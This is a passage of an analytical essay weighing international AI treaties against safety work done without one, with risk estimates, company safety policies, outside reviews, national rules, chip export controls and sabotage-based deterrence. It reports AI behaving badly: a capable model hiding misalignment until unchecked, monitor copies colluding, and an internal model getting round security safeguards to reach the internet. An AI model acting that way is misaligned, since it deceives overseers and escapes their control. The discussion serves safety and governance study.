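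Charbel Raphael objects that Plan B doesn't account for China. An American government cannot safely spend one to three years on caution if a Chinese company is only months behind. Greenblatt's short reply mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies but left open whether that would work or start a war. The objection is sound, but it has little effect on the overall risk. Doubling Plan B's risk to 26% adds only 1.3 percentage points, because Greenblatt gives the plan a 10% chance. The objection matters more for Plan C, which is more likely and also depends on a lead.

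The few months in Plan C would probably come at a crucial time. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said he expected AI to take over AI research completely around 2030 or 2031 and then to produce perhaps four or five years' worth of progress in one year. At that speed, a company could make as much progress in one extra month as it now makes in four or five. A short delay then could be worth more than a longer one today, but the company would have to recognize when that time had come.

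Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2040*, gave much gloomier estimates when he compared the scenario's plans in 2026. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), he puts the risk of takeover at 28% under a verified slowdown, 50% if the United States sabotages China, 60% if the leading company uses up its lead, and 75% in a race. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that the slowdown is much safer than the other plans. One reason is that he expects people to do about a million researcher-years of safety work before AI could take over in the slowdown, and about 200 in the race.

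The figure of 200 researcher-years can also be a reason to do safety work that would help without a treaty, because one more researcher would add half a percent to that total each year. One more would hardly matter if the total were a million.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Lifland gives a "great future" a 42% chance under the slowdown and 10% in the race, so the treaty's benefit is 32 percentage points by that measure, compared with 47 when counting only takeovers. Charbel Raphael worries less about AI seizing control than about a few people using it to hold power permanently. He gives extreme concentration of power or a gradual loss of human influence roughly a 40% chance. Better alignment would not prevent that, and could make it easier, because an obedient AI is more useful to a dictator. Someone with this worry should give research on misalignment a lower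 ΔV_N than Greenblatt would.

### Whether anything short of a treaty is enough

If MIRI's leaders are right that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, V_N is close to zero and other safety work can hardly raise it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls a halt the only acceptable way to deal with the risk, and rejects the main alternatives in turn:

- **Letting AI do the alignment research.** The first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or else people would have to get honest work out of systems that were not.
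- **Building defences.** Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay cheap to carry out and too hard to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could get the new tools first.
- **Waiting until the danger is clearer.** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require far more intrusive rules.

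They also point out that companies have failed at easier tasks. In 2025, people could still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheated on tests despite their developers' efforts to stop this.

Kokotajlo is also pessimistic because testing, which lets engineers find and correct the faults in most products, could miss the most important fault in an AI. A sufficiently capable AI could realise that it was misaligned and behave well until it no longer had to. He told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, and that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on people.

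These arguments are good reasons to think V_N is low, but they don't show that nothing can raise it. Scher and colleagues concede that automated alignment research "might work" if companies were far more cautious than they are now, though they consider it an irresponsible gamble. They also write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. If five years would help that much, it would be surprising for nine months to do nothing.

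Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took the opposite view in 2023. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that there is a real chance of avoiding takeover even if efforts to prevent it hardly grow. He therefore wanted a "playbook" of measures that each improve the odds, rather than a "plan", which suggests that the world is certain to fail unless several difficult steps all succeed. He was writing about much weaker models. The July 2026 break-ins make his confidence harder to share, although people caught those systems in time.

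No experiment can settle the value of V_N, and even close colleagues disagree about it. Five people who co-wrote *AI 2040* had discussed the same scenario for months, but according to Hamamoto their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover in a race ranged from Kokotajlo's 10% to Greenblatt's 55%. For the slowdown, their estimates were all between 70% and 81%, so they disagree mostly about what happens without a treaty.

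It is possible to work out how pessimistic someone has to be for treaty work to win. Suppose that the same money would improve either the odds of a treaty or the odds of a good outcome without one by the same small percentage, x. A probability v then rises by about x × v(1 − v). Treaty work adds x × p(1 − p)(V_T − V_N), and no-treaty work adds x × (1 − p)V_N(1 − V_N). Treaty work is better when:

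p(V_T − V_N) > V_N(1 − V_N)

As a rough rule, treaty work is the better choice when V_N is smaller than p × V_T, the chance of both getting a treaty and succeeding with it. If p is 0.1 and V_T is 0.5, V_N must be below about 0.05. If V_T is 0.9, the limit is about 0.09.

| View | p | V_T | V_N | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to MIRI's | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | Treaty work, by about 2½ times |
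| Close to Kokotajlo's | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | No-treaty work, by about 3 times |
| Greenblatt's in 2025 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.6 | No-treaty work, by about 15 times |

The MIRI figures are illustrative, since Scher and colleagues publish none. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover in a race and roughly 30% if a company uses up its lead, and V_N in the second row lies between the two. On these assumptions, no-treaty work ranks higher even for him, which is surprising because he leads the organisation behind the best-known plan for a slowdown.

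A funder who isn't sure whether MIRI or Greenblatt is right can average their views. If p is 0.1 in both cases, treaty work comes out ahead only if the funder is at least 88% confident in the MIRI row over the Greenblatt row. The threshold is this high because a treaty remains unlikely even if MIRI is right, so treaty work would gain only moderately in that case, compared with the large gain for no-treaty work if Greenblatt is right.

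MIRI's supporters can reject the assumption that money is equally effective whether it is spent on a treaty or on alignment. If few people have worked on a treaty, the first serious campaign might improve the odds much more than another alignment project would. Treaty work would have to be about three times as effective per dollar to persuade someone with Kokotajlo's numbers, and fifteen times to persuade someone with Greenblatt's. Three times seems possible, but fifteen is hard to believe while both governments refuse to consider a limit. It might become true for a few months after a disaster.

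The rule also assigns less value to no-treaty projects if the optimists are right. McBride and Thierer, who consider the dangers overstated, would put V_N close to 1. That would leave little to improve, and a treaty might only delay benefits. No-treaty work is most valuable when the outcome is in doubt.

Supporters of treaties disagree about V_T as well. Soares thinks Plan A would probably fail as written, because people working with AI on alignment would settle on wrong answers. He told Mowshowitz's readers that a complete shutdown "has a shot". He would still welcome an attempt at Plan A, since it might produce evidence that frightens leaders into a shutdown. In a discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, Plan A's authors concede that a shutdown might be better than their own plan. But they worry that it would collapse within a decade or so and leave alignment research further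 behind than a slowdown would.

### Whether planning for failure makes failure more likely

If everyone who cares about AI safety prepares for a world without a treaty, nobody will be left to argue for one. Mowshowitz lists "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" among the most common objections to Plan A, and answers both with "Not with that attitude." He points to the Covid pandemic, when governments closed most businesses and handed out trillions of dollars within months, though almost nobody expected either at the start of 2020. People who had prepared plans for this in January would have been very useful in March.

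The calculation can include this effect. In the original example, preparing for failure is worth 0.0036, so it would do more harm than good only if it lowered the chance of a treaty by more than 1.2 percentage points. One research project on monitoring AI agents could hardly do that, but the whole field could. If thousands of researchers and funders publicly gave up on a treaty and p fell from 10% to 5%, the loss would be 0.015, about four times what the example project is worth.

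The damage from public pessimism about a treaty would depend on which game the governments are playing. In a trust dilemma, a confident prediction that China will never sign gives Washington a reason to race. If Beijing prefers racing to any available deal, optimism will not change its mind and pessimism does little harm. Funders can avoid most of this damage by choosing, on their merits, projects that don't need a treaty, without announcing that diplomacy is hopeless.

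Preparing to do without a treaty could also make politicians complacent if companies appeared able to manage the danger themselves. But tests that reveal a model hiding its abilities, which would help companies even without a treaty, might also convince a president that one was necessary.

The weakness of relying on a treaty is that everything depends on one unlikely event. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, first thought that Plan A needed too many improbable things to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem was, and that the plan was the best available. Mowshowitz similarly argues that any account of the future, including the one that turns out to be true, will contain unlikely events.

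That defends Plan A against the charge of absurdity, but the plan could still be fragile. A plan that must meet five independent requirements, each 80% likely, has about a 33% chance of success. Three independent plans with a 33% chance each have about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. Greenblatt answers that Plan A does not need perfect execution, since verification and strong transparency would achieve much of the benefit even if governments did the rest badly. This makes the plan less fragile once a deal exists, but governments still have to agree to verification and transparency.

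Plans that don't depend on a treaty can be just as fragile. If a company's monitoring, tests and automated alignment research all rely on AI systems being honest, one deceptive model could defeat all three, and the 70% would not hold. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who expect to "muddle through" should also have to write out, step by step, how that would succeed. This fragility is a reason to support methods that fail for different reasons, and a treaty can be one of those methods.

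Greenblatt does roughly this. In 2025 he advised people to concentrate on Plans C and D, and in 2026 he helped write a detailed Plan A, which he called unlikely but worth pushing for. These positions are compatible because the ranking is of which project to fund next, not of whole fields. Funders take the best projects that don't need a treaty first, so each additional one is worth less, and eventually a good treaty project becomes the better choice.

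The Plan A team has also moved towards work that can start without a treaty. Hamamoto recounts that in August 2026 they suggested the United States might regulate its own companies and then invite other countries to join. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers build on American progress. If he is right, domestic rules would raise V_N and might also raise p.

### Sorting common kinds of safety work

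A project depends on a treaty to the extent that it would lose its value if we learned today that governments will never sign one. The table ranks projects from those that depend most on a treaty to those that help only without one or would hinder one.

| Work | Use if governments keep a treaty | Use without a treaty | Dependence on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting treaty terms and campaigning for signature | Makes the treaty possible, or improves it | Very little | Almost total |
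| Inspection tools that need access to a rival's data centres | Catch cheating | Little, unless companies adopt them voluntarily | High |
| Tracking AI chips | Finds hidden clusters | Helps enforce export controls | Medium |
| Hotlines and technical talks between rivals | Help settle disputes | Reduce misjudgements in a crisis | Medium |
| National rules for frontier developers | Enforce the treaty at home | Add some delay and outside scrutiny | Low |
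| Protecting model weights from theft | Stops thieves from starting secret projects | Protects a cautious developer's lead | Low |
| Alignment research and tests for misalignment | Use the time that the treaty buys | Reduce the risk directly, but with less time | Low |
| Monitoring and restricting AI agents inside companies | Makes permitted systems safer | Limits damage from misaligned systems | Low |
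| Defences against biological and cyber attacks | Protect against cheats and criminals | Protect against a wider range of attackers | Almost none |
| Preparing a leading company to spend its lead on safety | Little, because the treaty sets the pace | Could provide a few months | Useful mainly without one |
| Sabotaging a rival's AI projects | Would probably destroy the treaty | Might buy time, at the risk of war | Makes a treaty less likely |

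## Choose work that one company or one country can do alone

A company can monitor its own AI agents, and a state can require safety reports, without permission from Beijing or anyone else. But whoever acts alone has to stay competitive despite the safety tax, which is the competitive advantage that a developer or country loses by acting more safely than it otherwise would, whether in money, staff, computing power or customers. The tax can conveniently be measured in weeks of delay, because companies also measure their leads in weeks and months. If monitoring takes 5% of the computing power that a company would otherwise spend on research, and research slows in proportion, a year's progress takes about 19 extra days.

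Companies tend to drop burdensome safety measures first when competition intensifies, so a light burden can matter more than a large effect. Suppose a burdensome measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points but has only a 30% chance of still being in use when it is needed. Its average reduction is 3 points. A less burdensome measure that would cut the risk by 5 points and has a 90% chance of still being in use has an average reduction of 4.5 points.

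### Measures with a low tax

Alignment research is most likely to have a lasting effect when it produces a method that is cheap to use. In 2022, OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, using less than 2% of the computing power it had spent on the underlying model, GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The training had improved the product, and other developers soon used similar training. Few safety methods will do the same. If a method doubled the cost of running a model, developers would probably keep using it only if a law required it, so funders should ask researchers what a method costs as well as how well it works.

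AI may also make monitoring cheap. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, gives his own views in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He thinks today's models fail by misunderstanding a task or cutting corners, not by secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If so, one copy of a model can monitor another without colluding with it. If each monitor catches 80% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, three monitors together catch 99.2%. Barak concedes that more capable models might start to scheme, and if all three monitors colluded, they would catch nothing.

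Testing a model just before release is too late if the model is dangerous while only the company is using it. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before staff start using a new model. The company also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, so outsiders may learn the results later. The delay is modest. A week of tests on each of three models a year would set research back by at most three weeks, and by less if researchers kept working with the older model in the meantime.

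A company or country loses little by publishing safety methods, because a rival's safer model does it no harm. The Center for American Progress argues that American companies might gain from publishing their alignment and control research even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could use that research in models that anyone can download. Tests for hidden misalignment are usually a better choice than new training methods, which may also speed up rivals' progress.

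Security against theft is partly in a company's own commercial interest. Suppose a company has a 26-week lead and would lose all of it if someone stole its model weights. Cutting the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5% then saves 1.3 weeks of lead on average, so the company gains from any security that slows it by less than that. It has no commercial reason to go further, although a theft could also harm the public. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). That shows effort, but it is weak evidence about whether a foreign intelligence agency could still get in.

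### Spending part of a lead

Of the safety measures a company can take alone, delay sets it back the most, and only a company that is ahead can delay without falling behind. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. No safety incident forced the delay. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

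Anthropic's other new rule, a 14-day wait before using a frontier model to improve later ones, delays research by less than 14 days because researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, the delay is about 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days, and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants required by law would cause a delay of 30 to 45 days. The delay therefore grows as models become better at AI research, which is also when the wait matters most.

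Moving staff may do more for safety than the delay. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the dozens of staff already moved, mainly from teams that train and run the models, will work on safety and security indefinitely. If the next 100 staff all worked on alignment, they would add 100 researcher-years each year, half the total that Lifland expects in an entire race. This is an upper limit, because many of them will work on security and safeguards instead.

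Some safety researchers have broken with Anthropic because they think it pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. They think the company helped speed up AI development and is now undoing a few weeks of that speedup, which is less than even the shortest delay in Greenblatt's Plan C.

### What the companies have promised

Each leading company has a safety policy stating when it would hold back a model. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, with policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case is a written argument that a system's risks are acceptable.

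| Policy | What would make the company stop | What a rival's conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It is clearly ahead with a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | The duty ends if the lead does. If every competitor is demonstrably careful, Anthropic must match them or delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "Critical" capability, such as fully automating AI research, before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without them. It must admit this publicly, remain more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
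| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability and the company's governance body does not accept the safety case for releasing it. For models that speed up AI research, this also covers large-scale internal use | Google DeepMind may decline to adopt some protections if other developers don't |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all loosened their safety commitments within a six-month period. In 2023, Anthropic said it would pause if its safety work fell behind its models, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In October 2024, it added a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind made its protections depend on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its own escape clause that April.

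In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any protection it already had. But protection against most attacks by leading state hackers, known as RAND Security Level 4, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

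Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is plausible if the careful company does more to make the rest of the industry safer than to speed it up. The policy also says the old commitment took no account of rivals, which overlooks the 2024 footnote.

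Critics care more about the broken expectation. In a discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic's staff had described the old policy as binding. Anthropic has delayed a model when it probably didn't have to, so some observers went too far when they concluded, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that no company's safety promises are worth anything. In the autumn Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. However, the clause about being in the lead requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic can rarely have that evidence if companies are only a few months apart.

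The promise to match careful rivals is also unlikely to apply. It requires strong evidence that all competitors with such models are careful, so one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise. If there are four competitors and each is independently 80% likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 41%. Anthropic would also need to see the competitors' evidence, which companies have commercial reasons to hide.

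### What METR could check

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, covering misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, which will stop being true as models improve. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

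Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that the company had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

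The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report but did not investigate the company themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and they changed none of their conclusions at its request. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's argument had gaps, but it could not establish whether the models were misaligned.

METR has since had more access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's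 early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers, including the competitors whose behaviour is supposed to depend on Anthropic's, have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Companies could let reviewers from several trusted organisations see the same evidence, so that the public would not depend on a single one. The main drawback of outside review is the risk of leaks.

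### American rules

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for frontier models. The Center for American Progress says the framework amounts to a secret licensing system. OpenAI, for example, agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. By early September, the administration had not published the framework, and people had sued to obtain it. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American models faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones did.

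Secrecy also stops the framework from spreading. Other governments can't copy tests they haven't seen, and the Chinese government can't tell whether the United States holds its own companies to the standard it wants China to meet.

State laws are public but require less of developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These companies must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's law is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law also requires independent audits from 2028. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, and under them the company still decides whether to release a model.

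| Rule | What it requires | Whom it reaches | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal framework, ordered June 2026 | Unpublished; voluntary on paper | American frontier developers | Exempts Chinese open-weight models |
| California, from January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers using over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | No general exemption, but smaller models fall below the threshold |
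| New York, from January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Large frontier developers | Hard to enforce against a company with no business in the state |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Independent audits from January 2028 | Frontier developers | The same difficulty as in New York |
| EU AI Act, duties from August 2025 | Risk assessment, testing, security, incident reports | Anyone placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; the strictest duties start at 10^25 operations | Covers foreign models; open-weight ones lose their exemption if they pose a systemic risk |

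Some foreign models fall outside the European and Californian rules without any special exemption, because their training used too little computation. DeepSeek's V3 used about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. California's penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Publicity and the duty not to make false statements probably influence such a company more than the fine does.

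The federal government might override the states. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised a leaked draft bill from Anthropic for overriding so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote the next month that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed.

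### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can impose higher costs on companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, order changes to it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

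A developer of a model with systemic risk must look for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. An official code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has the same legal duties, but it must show in some other way that it meets them.

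Most of the Act's duties apply only when a company puts a model on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that a company in California keeps in-house. The code partly fills this gap because it calls for signatories to assess risks during development. It is still a weak check on automated AI research, where a model can do harm long before anyone sells it.

### Whether national rules hand the lead to others

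Critics of unilateral rules have a good example in the American framework, which restricts domestic models while letting people download Chinese ones. It burdens American companies without removing comparable abilities from the market. A government could reduce this problem by applying the same tests to any model that American cloud companies offer, wherever it was built. These tests would not cover someone who runs a downloaded model on private machines.

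The objection is weaker against reporting laws. If compliance took 20 full-time employees at $1 million each, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, and the effect on its lead would be hard to detect. The objection is stronger against repeated delays, because an American lead of 6 to 12 months could survive one six-week delay but not a six-week delay for every model.

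A country's rules can also spread abroad when developers want access to its market. A developer that wants European customers has to test its model, and that testing benefits everyone who uses the model. Restrictions on release spread less well because companies can obey them only where they apply. In 2024, Meta avoided uncertainty about European rules by withholding some of its Llama models from Europe while releasing them elsewhere. A country also has little leverage over a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing there.

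Companies may copy a competitor's safety practices even if market access doesn't influence them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practices. His evidence is anecdotal, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The timing of the safety policies is consistent with it, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's. But the escape clauses appeared just as close together, so companies may copy each other's weakened commitments just as readily.

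Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the United States could influence China by being honest about what it has observed in its own incidents and how it has responded. The Center for American Progress quotes her in its argument for a technical briefing on the OpenAI break-in. The briefing would take almost no resources and could help even if Beijing imposed no rules in return. That makes it more promising than hoping Beijing will copy a slowdown that leaves China behind.

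On balance, unilateral rules about testing, reporting and security are worth the small burden they impose, and they can spread to others. Unilateral delays are worthwhile when a company or country has a real lead and specific work to do with the time. If it kept delaying indefinitely, it would eventually lose its lead unless others delayed too.

### Signs that a measure is failing

A safety measure that slows a company down reduces its lead with every model until rivals adopt the measure too. If the measure delays each generation by one week and the company is 12 weeks ahead, the lead lasts 12 generations. If rivals copy it after three generations, the company loses only three weeks. Before adopting such a measure, a company should decide how long it will continue alone and what it will do when that time is up. Otherwise it is likely to drop the measure in a hurry, just as the race becomes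 most dangerous.

Changes to a threshold deserve suspicion when a model is about to cross it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. Under the July wording, AI could make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be and still not cross the threshold, as long as overall progress was not accelerating. Anthropic's reason was that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and months later it announced that it had reached the threshold anyway. The threshold would have been useless if the company had kept changing the definition to avoid that announcement.

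A delay's failure is harder to notice when the company uses the time for something else. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model, but it could still make existing models more capable with further training. The January model might then start from a stronger position, and the delay would have done little for safety. Outside evaluators can check how the company used its staff and computing power, provided they keep their access and the company does not redact their findings.

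A national rule is failing if the riskiest work moves to where the rule doesn't apply. Companies might keep their strongest models for internal use, which avoids most of the duties the EU imposes, or train them in a country with fewer rules. Regulators who count only released models would then see compliance improve while the danger grew.

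## Choose ways for rival states to limit danger without a treaty

A country's own rules don't stop a rival from building dangerous AI. Even without a treaty, the United States and China can try to influence what the other builds. Either can keep a large enough lead to take precautions without falling behind, threaten to disrupt the other's most dangerous projects, gather allies, or cooperate with the other on a few narrow problems.

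### Keep a lead and spend it on caution

The United States tries to keep a lead mainly through export controls. Since October 2022, it has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. The chip limits reduce how much compute Chinese companies can buy now, and the machine limits reduce how much they can make later.

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei explained how holding China back could help safety. He expected two evenly matched countries to keep pushing ahead, because it would be too risky for either to stop. If the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. The United States could also gain a lead by speeding up, but that would leave it less time to be careful, so he preferred to hold China back.

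The American lead in compute is very large. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and its newest chip is about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year and will stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei is limited most by its supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

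Data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Its chips equal about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is rough, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1.475 million H100s, which would put Horinger at 5.5% of its computing power.

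Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that they have access to the equivalent of a million H100s through foreign cloud services this year, and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's total output for 2026 is worth about 750,000 H100s if each chip equals half of one. Renting is therefore a big gap in the controls, but Amodei pointed out that a government can cut off rented chips instantly. It can't recall chips that a company has already sold, or a model that someone has already trained.

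The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), found that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap may have widened again by late November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a possible gap of up to nine months. He blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

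Percentages and months are hard to compare because a 6% gap is three months if the best scores rise by 2% a month, but a year if they rise by half a percent a month. Chinese developers have kept their models close with far fewer chips partly because they train efficiently and can learn from published methods. Keeping up may get harder once AI systems do most of the research, because a company with more chips can run more of those systems.

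Selling China more chips could shrink the gap in compute quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. So far, both governments have obstructed such sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that Chinese buyers had to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad. Those companies therefore could not use the chips without breaking one of the rules.

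A lead makes the world safer only if somebody uses it for caution, and there is some evidence that companies will. In Amodei's 2025 example, the United States used a quarter of its lead this way. He now puts the lead at 6 to 12 months, so a quarter would be about six weeks to three months. Anthropic's six-week delay is at the bottom of this range. According to Roytburg, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

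However, a country's lead over its rival is hard for its companies to use, because they are also racing each other. Suppose the best American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. It can delay for two months before it loses first place at home, so the other seven months go unused. Amodei's answer in 2025 was that a single law can bind all American companies, whereas nothing comparable binds the United States and China. Chip controls can therefore provide time for caution, but it would probably take a domestic law to make the companies use most of it, and no American law does so yet.

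### Threaten to sabotage a dangerous project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rivals deter each other from building superintelligence alone, which it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A country that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear that the rival would dominate it, or that nobody could control the system. It would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, attacking data centres with military force. If every government expects this, none gains by trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals are already in this situation, because large AI projects are fragile and easy to find.

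The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the mechanism is different. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. A first strike costs I to attempt. With probability π it destroys the enemy's weapons and wins a prize V, and otherwise the attacker suffers destruction D. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than:

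V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

With I = 10 and D = 1,000, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 1,020 when the chance of success is 50%, or 9,100 when it is 10%. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore discourage one by making it less likely to succeed. The same paper argues that an AI race has no equivalent to these weapons, because the loser could not strike back at a winner that dominated it in every way. A country that waited would not be safe either, since it would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. The paper's conclusion depends on the winner's dominance being total, an assumption Fearon disputes.

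MAIM is meant to avoid this problem by having rivals act before anyone has won. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it needs no retaliation and can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But it needs rivals to see the project in time, share some idea of what would provoke them, and keep a clash from becoming a war.

A breakthrough inside a large data centre is much harder to see than the data centre itself. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argues that AI could improve itself to a dangerous level within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. But if progress is too slow, Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, nobody gains a decisive lead and rivals have no reason to sabotage anything. MAIM therefore works best when progress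 is neither very fast nor very slow.

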